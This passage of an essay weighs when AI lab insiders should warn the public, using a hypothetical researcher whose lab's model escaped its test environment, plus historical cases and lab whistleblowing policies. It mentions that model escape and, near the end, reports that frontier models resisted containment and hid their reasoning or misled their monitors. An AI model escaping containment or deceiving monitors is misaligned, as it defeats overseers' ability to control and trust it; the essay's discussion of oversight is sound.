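- She is justified in believing both of those things.
- Both beliefs are true.

Ruth easily meets the first two conditions. Davis requires neither documents that would convince an outsider nor a good chance of success, so his account doesn't exclude AI warnings as De George's does. Whether it applies depends on whether the lab is doing something seriously wrong.

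William Saunders, who spent three years on alignment teams at OpenAI, offers one argument that an insider might be morally bound to warn people. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he rejects actions that impose significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Some physicists had feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders writes that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high for that test, and Ruth's 15% is 150 times that.

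A colleague with the same estimate could answer that a more careless lab would build the same system anyway, so their lab reduces the risk by building it first. Saunders would want evidence that the rival is close, is more careless, and would refuse to slow down even if their lab did. Test results can't settle this disagreement. On Davis's account, a person who accepts the colleague's argument has no duty to warn, even if she thinks AI will probably kill everyone.

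Wrongdoing by the lab is easier to argue in the case of the escape. The escape itself may be an honest failure. But if the lab publishes a safety report that calls its test environments secure, cites the work of Ruth's team and omits the escape, it deceives its readers and uses her work to do it. She would then have a duty to correct the report, whatever she thinks about extinction and even if she expects nobody to listen. Telling a regulator could be enough to meet that duty.

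Leaving the company might not be enough. Saunders considers leaving the safest default for someone who can't uphold their principles at a company, and he had planned to go "mostly quietly" to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed. If Ruth resigned, she would stop contributing, but customers would still rely on a report that cites her tests.

Davis's account has an odd gap, because it doesn't cover a cleaner who finds the test log in a bin. He contributed nothing to the deception, so complicity gives him no reason to speak, though his warning could help just as many people. He does have a reason under ordinary morality, because most of us think a person should prevent a great harm when doing so requires little sacrifice. Davis also requires the insider's beliefs to be true, so Ruth can't be certain whether she has the duty. If she is sincere and careful but mistaken, she has no duty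 to speak, though it would be harsh to blame her for speaking.

Davis explains better than De George why Ruth owes the public more than a stranger does, but De George's demand for evidence is still a useful check on how much she should claim. She should report the escape and her objection inside the company now, and she has a duty to go further if the lab uses her work to mislead people. She has no comparable duty to announce her 15% estimate, but she shouldn't deny it if someone asks.

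### Protecting oneself while others stay uninformed

Neither philosopher discusses an insider who acts on a warning but keeps it to herself, as Ruth would if she moved her family and told nobody why. The best-documented recent example comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Richard Burr, a Republican senator from North Carolina, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and sat on the health committee, which gave him access to non-public briefings. On 7 February 2020 he and Senator Lamar Alexander published an article on the Fox News website saying that the United States was "better prepared than ever before" for threats like the coronavirus. Six days later Burr sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million in 33 transactions, according to disclosure forms examined by ProPublica. Some of the shares were in hotel companies. The stock market began to crash the following week.

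The SEC later alleged in a court filing that Burr spoke for 50 seconds with his brother-in-law, Gerald Fauth, on the day of the sale, and that Fauth phoned a broker about a minute later and sold shares too.

On 27 February Burr spoke at a lunch for the Tar Heel Circle, a club whose members paid between $500 and $10,000 to join. According to a recording that NPR obtained, he told the audience that the virus spread much more aggressively than anything in recent history and was "probably more akin to the 1918 pandemic", which killed tens of millions of people. He advised them to reconsider business trips to Europe, 13 days before President Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe.

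Burr said he had relied only on public news, particularly CNBC's reports from Asia. The FBI seized his phone in May 2020, and he stepped aside as committee chair. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2021 without charging him. The SEC ended its own without taking action in January 2023, just after he left the Senate. Prosecutors had also looked at trades linked to Senators Kelly Loeffler, James Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein, but dropped those inquiries in May 2020. All three denied wrongdoing. Loeffler and her husband had begun selling on 24 January, the day of a private briefing for senators, but she said outside advisers made the trades without her knowledge.

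Nobody proved a crime, and Burr's defence was legally plausible, since China had locked down Wuhan three weeks before he sold. But these outcomes don't settle whether he behaved well.

If Burr's main wrong was selling his shares, his victims were the buyers, who lost some money. Had he published his comparison with the 1918 pandemic on the morning of 13 February and sold that afternoon, they would have had little reason to complain. If his main wrong was staying silent, many other officials who attended briefings and sold nothing were equally guilty. His silence was still worse than most people's, because voters pay senators to look after their interests and he had written the main US law on preparing for pandemics.

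The reassurance probably did the most harm, because it could lead people who trusted him to take fewer precautions. His article was about how well prepared the country was and did not call the virus mild, and he may have grown more worried in the weeks before the lunch. But by the lunch he thought his judgement worth sharing with paying members, and he left the reassuring article uncorrected for everyone else. The sale made this worse, because it suggests he was already worried and gave him a financial reason to keep others calm until he had finished selling.

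Ruth hasn't sold any shares or reassured anyone, and she holds no public office. Her move would take nothing from her neighbours, unlike buying up the town's respirators. The main objection is that she treats her evidence as strong enough to act on for her own children but not for other people's.

Ruth can reasonably want stronger evidence before urging others to move than before moving herself. She may spend $40,000 of her own money on a precaution that will probably turn out to be unnecessary, but if a public warning led 1,000 families to do the same, they would spend $40 million on her guess. She can still give her neighbours her opinion and her reasons, without the confidential facts, and let them decide. If the risk is serious enough for her to uproot her family, its uncertainty is a poor excuse for never raising it even with friends.

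She must also be careful about what she says when she leaves. A neighbour who asks why the house is for sale has no right to hear about the escape, and Ruth can decline to explain. If she says they are moving for the schools, she falsely reassures him, as Burr did on a larger scale. It would be much worse if she spent her last week at the lab helping to write a statement that its testing is secure.

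## When is it better to stay silent?

Ruth has no duty to announce her 15% estimate, but she is free to do so. Some people who share her fears would advise her to keep quiet, for better reasons than cowardice or greed.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

In 2025, Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, responded to a call for safety researchers at labs to speak out publicly for a ban on the most dangerous AI. He expected that people would either ignore such a statement from him or notice it, in which case it would annoy colleagues and reduce his say in how the lab builds its models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, was already warning the public, and Nanda doubted that a handful of employees would add much. He worried less about being fired than about senior managers coming to see safety researchers as troublemakers,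 which would also hurt colleagues who had said nothing. He thought an internal memo would do more good.

Nanda also said he would be surprised if even 50 lab employees publicly called for everyone, including their own employer, to be stopped. The following year, more than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they were calling for much less than a ban, so this doesn't prove him wrong.

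One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging lab staff to quit, makes a similar case. The commenter puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% but still thinks worried staff should probably stay in their jobs, because their replacements would be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The commenter wants worried staff to still be there when many of them can demand a pause together.

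Another worry is that if Ruth published how the model got out, attackers could try the same method elsewhere, and her description might end up in later models' training data. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people working on defences, or people who want a weapon. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the method but a poor reason to hide the escape, since Ruth could say that a model got out without explaining how.

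But disclosing even the bare fact could speed up a race. Managers at a rival lab might mainly conclude that Ruth's employer has a more capable model than they do, and hurry to catch up.

False alarms also make later warnings less credible. In the same 2025 debate, a researcher who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development said the call now looked premature. Warnings that come too early may exhaust the political will for a pause. A later pause would also have more evidence behind it and better AI tools for safety research. This argument is persuasive if the danger grows slowly and visibly, but otherwise the convincing evidence may arrive too late for a pause to help.

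The risk of causing panic seems to me the weakest of these reasons to stay silent. Evan Hubinger's public estimate, at least, did not frighten investors away from Anthropic's shares two months later. A vague warning can still frighten people without giving them anything useful to do.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his co-authors offer a more general argument for restraint, which applies even to careful, unselfish people. It rests on what they call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take an action alone, and each decides by her own judgement of the common good, the group will take the action too often, because the member who most overrates it will go ahead. The same problem arises in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

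Suppose that 20 insiders know how the model escaped, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each insider is right 19 times out of 20, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is 23% with five insiders and over 99% with 100. To keep that chance at 5% in a group of 20, each insider could be wrong only about once in 390 times.

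The 64% chance of a harmful publication depends on the insiders making their mistakes independently. Colleagues who share the same evidence, as Ruth's team does, tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the chance towards 5%.

In the general version of the model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of that error (roughly the size of a typical mistake), each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

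Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible real case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The paper leaves open whether they were wrong.

One remedy is for the insiders to talk to each other before anyone acts. If they can't, Ruth can suppose she is the only one of the 20 in favour. With 19 judgements against hers, she should want a much stronger case than if she were deciding alone. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever she thinks the benefit is above zero, but when four people can act, each should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

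The insiders could also agree on a rule for when to publish. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference the following February could work out safety guidelines. If Ruth's group agreed that nobody would publish unless at least three of them independently favoured it, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 64% to about 7.5%. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," Ruth would follow the rule but could go on believing that the others were wrong.

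### When everyone waits

Now suppose that a warning is badly needed, and that each of the 20 insiders has a 95% chance of recognising this. If they have agreed to speak only when all 20 are in favour, the chance that they give the warning is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Bostrom and his co-authors recognise this as the same problem in reverse, because any one member can now block a good action. They mention the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and who had to stay because one giantess refused.

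The rule of three avoids this problem as long as people say what they think. But suppose insiders fear for their jobs, and each has only a 5% chance of backing a warning that is needed. If anyone may speak alone, there is a 64% chance that somebody will. The rule of three cuts that chance to 7.5%, so it would prevent most of the needed warnings as well as most of the harmful publications.

The paper concedes that its advice makes things worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act alone. Labs seem to me to be such groups, at least for public criticism, because their staff have large shareholdings, confidentiality agreements and friends at work. One former OpenAI employee said in the 2025 debate that he had been afraid to talk publicly while he was there, even at a time when he didn't much mind whether he kept the job.

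Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, is the obvious counterexample to the rule that insiders should defer to their colleagues. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that an insider could imagine a vote that includes outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also argues against deferring, citing their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Their answer is that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, which is plausible but hard to test.

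Everyone has a stake in whether AI is safe, but people can't vote on whether to reveal a secret without first learning it. Ruth could get closer to such a vote by telling a regulator about the escape, since the regulator can consult other experts and decide how much to publish. She would be acting without her colleagues' agreement, but she would leave the irreversible decision to publish to someone else.

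### Secrets and opinions

The unilateralist's curse is worst when one person's act decides the outcome for everyone and can't be reversed. For example, if 19 insiders keep an escape method secret but one posts it online, the method is public and can't be made secret again.

Ruth's 15% estimate differs from a secret because a colleague who puts the risk at 1% can publicly disagree. Bostrom and his co-authors contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group's average judgement tends to be accurate if its members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Whether a secret gets out depends on the insider most inclined to reveal it, whereas the public can consider the whole range of opinions if people across that range speak. If only the most frightened of the 20 insiders give their estimates, the public will think insiders are more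 worried than they are, and the best correction is for the calmer ones to speak as well.

The curse therefore gives Ruth little reason to hide her estimate, unless the estimate itself would reveal a secret. Revealing only that the escape happened is an intermediate case. She couldn't take it back, but it would help an attacker far less than revealing the method would.

### Is hiding a belief a kind of lying?

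Some critics think worried insiders are far too willing to hide their opinions. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) describe an argument they kept hearing from people concerned about AI. These people said it would be wonderful to stop the race to AGI, but it couldn't be done. They therefore supported milder policies in public and kept quiet about what they really wanted, so that politicians would take them seriously.

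Leahy and Alfour call this lying, since it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also think it is bad strategy. When they asked for a halt, people told them this was a minority view even among safety researchers, and they blamed researchers who agreed with them only in private. Each person who hides a supposedly extreme opinion makes it look more extreme, so the next person has a stronger reason to hide it too. They propose a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs on grave matters, even if honesty seems to raise the chance of disaster.

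Readers objected strongly. One pointed out that most people don't call an omission a lie, and that a campaigner who would like a $20 minimum wage can honestly argue for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another doubted that most of the accused wanted to stop all progress. If they didn't, the essay was treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the essay singled out for his silence, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that slower development would be less risky, and usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult.

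Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said that the kind of pause matters. Stopping only the largest training runs might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, so it is hard to endorse a pause in one sentence. Christiano's colleague Eric Neyman objected that accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence makes further discussion with them almost impossible.

The critics are right to object to the word "lying", and the accusation probably drove away people who might have agreed with the rest of the essay. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a contributor who had moved to Washington rejected the talk of lies and cowardice, but accepted that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. That point seems to me the part of the essay worth keeping. The argument for staying silent to keep one's influence leaves out this effect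 on colleagues who want to speak.

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau developed this point in the 2025 essay that Nanda was answering. They addressed people who join labs to make AI safer even though they think the race should stop. Bagiński and Buteau accept that such people may stay, but argue that they should say publicly that they would prefer all the labs to stop together.

Their main reason is that coordination needs common knowledge. The people who want a halt must each know that many others want it too. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers would sign a call for every lab to slow down, but only if they expected at least 30 signatures. If each guesses that about ten colleagues agree, nobody signs, and the lack of signatures seems to confirm the guess.

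Bagiński and Buteau also fear that staying silent changes the insider herself. She joins to reform the company and puts off speaking until she has more influence. Each compromise looks reasonable when she makes it, but eventually she defends a job she would once have refused, arguing that somebody worse would replace her. Outsiders can't tell her from a colleague who stays for the salary, since both say the same things in public.

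The temptation is real, but the essay gives no evidence of how often people give in to it, and speaking out wouldn't necessarily protect them. An Anthropic employee who favoured a long worldwide moratorium replied that he regularly said so at work and did not find that it hurt him socially. Another commenter disliked the proposal that the safety community should distrust the motives of lab staff who stay silent. If that became the custom, he expected people to feel pressured to make extreme statements. Outsiders would then learn much less from such statements, because some signatories wouldn't mean them.

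Nanda and Nate Soares, who wants a halt, disagreed mostly about whether a few more people speaking out would matter. Soares said that when labs talk about risk but never ask for everyone to be stopped, elected officials take it as a sign that the labs aren't serious. He thought that even a dozen respected people speaking out at one lab could make it easier for others to express the same view. Nanda agreed that changing opinion inside a lab was worthwhile, but thought that raising the issue internally would achieve this with less damage.

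### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left a dangerous project over his beliefs and kept his reasons private for decades. He had realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He did nothing with the idea until war broke out. Then, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he took his plan to James Chadwick, his superior in Liverpool.

Bostrom and colleagues treat Joseph Rotblat's decision to speak as another possible case of the curse, and credit it with setting off Britain's bomb project. His decision may have mattered less than they suggest. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were soon working on the problem independently in Birmingham.

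In early 1944 Rotblat joined the American project at Los Alamos. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, describes his "disagreeable shock" that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Fear of a German bomb had been his only reason for taking part, so he asked to leave.

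The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that the conversations reported in it were fabricated. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to The New York Review of Books, whose writer had exchanged emails with him. He and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning the real reason, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

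Rotblat stopped contributing to a weapon he no longer thought justified when he left, and he avoided arrest by keeping quiet. His departure had no visible effect on the project. The United States tested a bomb the following July and dropped two on Japanese cities in August. He later told The Independent that he had felt "angry rather than guilty".

Rotblat's silence did lose him an audience that might have listened. According to him, fear of Germany had also been the main motive for many of the other scientists. Some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers, and an open resignation might have encouraged them in particular.

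Rotblat's colleagues may also have lacked his information about Germany. Groves tried to limit the news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working, according to a comment by his biographer, Stan Norris, on a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein. Rotblat's colleagues already knew how to build the bomb, so he could have argued with them about whether to finish it and revealed nothing about its design. It is unclear whether anyone would have followed him, and he might well have gone to prison.

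The order to keep quiet doesn't explain why Rotblat stayed silent about his departure for forty years. He campaigned against nuclear weapons soon after the war, helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's interviewer that for a long time he had not wanted to discuss his exit, and that he wrote the 1985 article only under pressure from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mitchell (2023), in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, recalls that he was editing a leading antinuclear magazine at the time and had never heard of Rotblat, who was, as far as anyone can tell, the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds.

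The delay also makes Rotblat's reasons harder to check. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Chadwick was in a dispute with the Americans over foreign scientists and had reason to remove anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Brown's account and Rotblat's own may both be true, but a 1944 resignation letter giving his reasons would have been much better evidence than a 1985 article.

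### Details, opinions and false reassurance

Few people would blame Rotblat for keeping the bomb's design secret. Withholding his opinion of the project is easier to criticise, though he had a strong excuse. Citing his worry about his wife also did harm. The worry was real, but colleagues who heard that explanation had no reason to suspect that he objected to the bomb. If he had refused to explain, some of them might have wondered whether he did.

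Ruth can likewise keep the escape method from the public while it is dangerous and share it with people who can fix the weakness. She will find it harder to withhold her 15% estimate honestly when she talks about AI safety in public, because listeners may mistake her silence about the danger for confidence. Nanda argues that people should assume employees of large companies aren't fully speaking their minds, though he admits that some viewers may draw wrong conclusions from his own interviews. I doubt that most listeners assume this. Ruth could prevent the misunderstanding by saying that she has serious worries she isn't free to discuss.

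A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay gives a harder example. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This was true but incomplete, and a senator could easily have thought he meant something much milder than extinction.

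If a senator asked Ruth whether one of her lab's models had ever escaped, she could decline to answer or offer to answer in private, but she could not honestly say that the lab's testing had gone well.

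## Does raising a concern inside the company work?

Neel Nanda expected an internal memo to do more good than a public protest. Ruth ought to report the escape inside her lab before she tells anyone outside. The effect of either the memo or the report depends on who receives it and whether that person can change anything.

### Where a report goes

Ruth would normally start with her manager or her team. Colleagues can often fix a faulty test themselves, so she would need a formal channel only if they won't act or are part of the problem.

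OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as breaking a law or company rule, from "AI safety concerns", such as weak safeguards or gaps in testing. If Ruth worked there and reported misconduct, the company would aim to acknowledge her report within two business days and normally update her within 30 days.

When an employee reports a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team reviews it with subject experts and tells her when they have finished, but OpenAI sets no deadline. The reviewers may decide that the right people have already considered the concern, or they may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks someone has broken a specific rule should therefore name it, because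 that may bring her report under the stricter procedure.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises lab employees, had made 13 recommendations on OpenAI's previous policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them. It found that the new policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no right of appeal and no direct path to the board committee.

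Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous line. The anonymous line is only for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards its models need. AIWI points out that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The anonymous line would therefore not cover an escape that worried Ruth but did not breach the scaling policy.

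Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). DeepMind's staff use its parent company's channels, and Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation. Alphabet warns anonymous helpline callers that it can't contact them, so they have to check back.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
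|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a formal report? | The responsible scaling officer, for breaches of the scaling policy | The Compliance team, for safety concerns | A manager, Employee Relations, Ethics & Compliance or Alphabet's helpline |
| Can it be anonymous? | Yes, for those breaches | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reach the board? | Under the 2024 scaling policy, the officer briefs directors on serious cases | Only if reviewers escalate it | DeepMind has published no rule |
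| What follow-up does the company promise? | Under the 2024 policy, an investigation of reported breaches | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice at the end of the review for safety concerns | Google described its timeframes to the Future of Life Institute, but DeepMind has published no policy |

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders (Axios'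 *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)).

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of it, and will not punish critics by taking away pay or shares they have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
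3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Together these imply that Ruth could publish her 15% estimate at any time, but should first report the escape through the anonymous process. If that process failed, she could tell the public, revealing no more than necessary. If her lab had no adequate process, she could go public straight away. That last provision gives labs a reason to build a good process, but it also leaves a frightened employee to judge whether the existing one is adequate.

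In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders illustrates the principles with two versions of an imaginary company, AICorp, both of which could truthfully announce that they have a hotline to the board. The good version sends each anonymous report simultaneously to every director, an official at a relevant regulator and a technical expert at another government body. In the bad version, the hotline goes to a single director, who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing.

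He also gives a subtler bad example, in which AICorp encourages staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all", but quietly reprimands anyone who writes something negative. Outsiders then read only praise, which they may take as evidence that the work is going well, so they would be better off with no posts at all.

Saunders also gives examples of how employees should and should not behave. In the good example, Eve reports a concern to AICorp, whose policy promises a response within 30 days. She waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In the bad example, she ignores AICorp's working channel for reporting concerns and posts a rant on Twitter that includes the company's intellectual property.

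Eve can tell when the process has failed because AICorp set a deadline. An OpenAI employee with a safety concern has no such deadline and could wait months without knowing whether anyone is still reviewing it. The employee can partly solve this by asking in her report for an answer by a specific date and keeping a lawful record of when she asked.

Labs have made some progress towards the letter's demands. Of the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), only OpenAI had a public policy as of November 2025. Anthropic has since published a narrower one, and California now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But at both OpenAI and Anthropic, anonymous reports still go to the company's own staff, who decide what to pass on.

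Progress on the first principle has been uneven. OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticise it, and dropped the threat shortly before the letter appeared. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were still contesting contracts that ban criticism for life. Google says it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers want it to change the old contracts too, and they have a good case, because the ban can still frighten someone who doesn't know the company never enforces it.

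### What hotline records show

The best evidence that internal reporting can work comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports made through hotlines at US public companies. The records came from NAVEX, whose system Anthropic uses for its anonymous reporting line.

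Stubben and Welch compared the number of internal reports at each company with its later fines and lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in reports (roughly the difference between an average company and one with a fairly busy hotline) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

The effect on lawsuits is modest, but many managers would have expected the opposite because they tend to see a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. The most likely explanation is that employees report more when they expect someone to listen, and managers can then fix problems before they reach court. However, the study is observational, so it can't rule out that managers who welcome complaints are also more careful in general and would have fewer lawsuits even without a hotline.

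Surveys give a darker picture of what happens to people who report misconduct. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of US workers, 86% of those who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, and 79% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The exact retaliation figure is hard to trust because it was 44% only three years earlier, and respondents may count anything from being snubbed to being fired. Even 44% would give Ruth a reason to talk to a lawyer before reporting.

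Internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, according to research by Kohn and colleagues cited by AIWI. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure can't establish that. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally, and internal and external whistleblowers face the same risk, then 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal whistleblowers.

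### What transfers poorly to AI

Most hotline reports concern things like harassment, theft or conflicts of interest. The company has a rule against the conduct, an investigator can find out whether someone broke it, and senior managers may not have known about the conduct. Ruth's report of the escape is fairly similar, especially if someone hid the escape from the board.

Her 15% estimate is different because a lab may break no law or company policy by training a more powerful model before it knows how to control it. The lab's chief executive has probably heard the objection many times and may have made it himself. A hotline helps when leaders lack information, but these leaders have much the same information as Ruth and have chosen a different strategy.

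In its policy, OpenAI asks employees who have such disagreements to consider whether leaders made the decision in good faith, with sound reasons and after real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible advice for most product launches, because no company could function if every outvoted employee escalated. It is less reassuring when the employee fears a catastrophe, because sincere people can debate a question thoroughly and still get it wrong.

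Stubben and Welch's measure of success, fewer fines and lawsuits, also fits AI badly. Fines and lawsuits follow harms that courts can attribute to a company, often within a few years, so a lab could face very few of them before a disaster.

### The Challenger engineers

Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Morton Thiokol easily got a hearing for their concerns but failed to stop the Challenger launch. Boisjoly had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill people. On the evening of 27 January 1986, he and his colleagues made their case to NASA on a conference call.

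They expected the seals to be at about 29°F the next morning, far below the 53°F of the coldest previous launch, and feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints in time. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected that hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, so the data did not prove that cold had caused the leaks.

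Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, voted to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

The managers who overruled the engineers had reversed the burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data. A lab employee can easily end up in the same position, since nobody can prove that a new model will cause a disaster. In her report, Ruth should therefore name the decision she wants postponed and ask what evidence of safety the lab requires before going ahead.

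The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the warning also never reached the officials who made the final decision to launch, so they did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it. They might have launched anyway, but a rule that sent any such objection to them would have given them the chance to ask why the advice had changed.

Challenger is a slightly unfair example, since engineers have surely objected to many other launches that went well. Managers can't stop a launch every time someone objects, which is one more reason to decide in advance how much evidence a launch needs.

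### Leaving, staying and being heard

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives a general account of when complaints work. A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Managers pay more attention to complaints from someone they might lose, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

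Both effects are probably strong at AI labs. A leading researcher can find another job within days, so her threat to resign is credible, and losing her would hurt the lab. Ruth's threat is weaker if she would lose millions of dollars in unvested shares, because her managers know the vesting schedule. But if all the worried researchers leave, the next internal debate will be among people who are less worried.

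Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose failures affect everyone. A customer who switches toaster brands no longer needs to care about the old one, but Ruth could still be harmed by her lab's models after she resigned. This gives her a reason to stay and argue for longer than an unhappy customer would.

However, an insider could stay too long. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues listened politely and treated them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. Since nobody expected them to resign, their colleagues risked little by hearing them out. A lab could treat its safety team the same way.

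In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), a former employee describes trying from the inside to stop the company's classified deal with the Pentagon. The deal was lawful, and the attempt ended in the employee's resignation. According to the version in Transformer, the deal included no binding concessions to the employees who had raised ethical concerns. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had sought safety guarantees when he sold the company to Google, but later decided to rely on trust and a seat "at the table". The writer doubts that the seat achieved much but grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

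This is one person's account of a failed campaign, and the writer warns that readers can't check its descriptions of private conversations. But it is a good example of the problem with objecting to a company strategy that is lawful. The employees couldn't point to a broken rule, so the company could listen to them without being obliged to do anything.

### What staff were saying in November 2026

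By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a false account of it.

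Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Internal use would also make internal reporting more important, because almost no one outside the company could notice if something went wrong.

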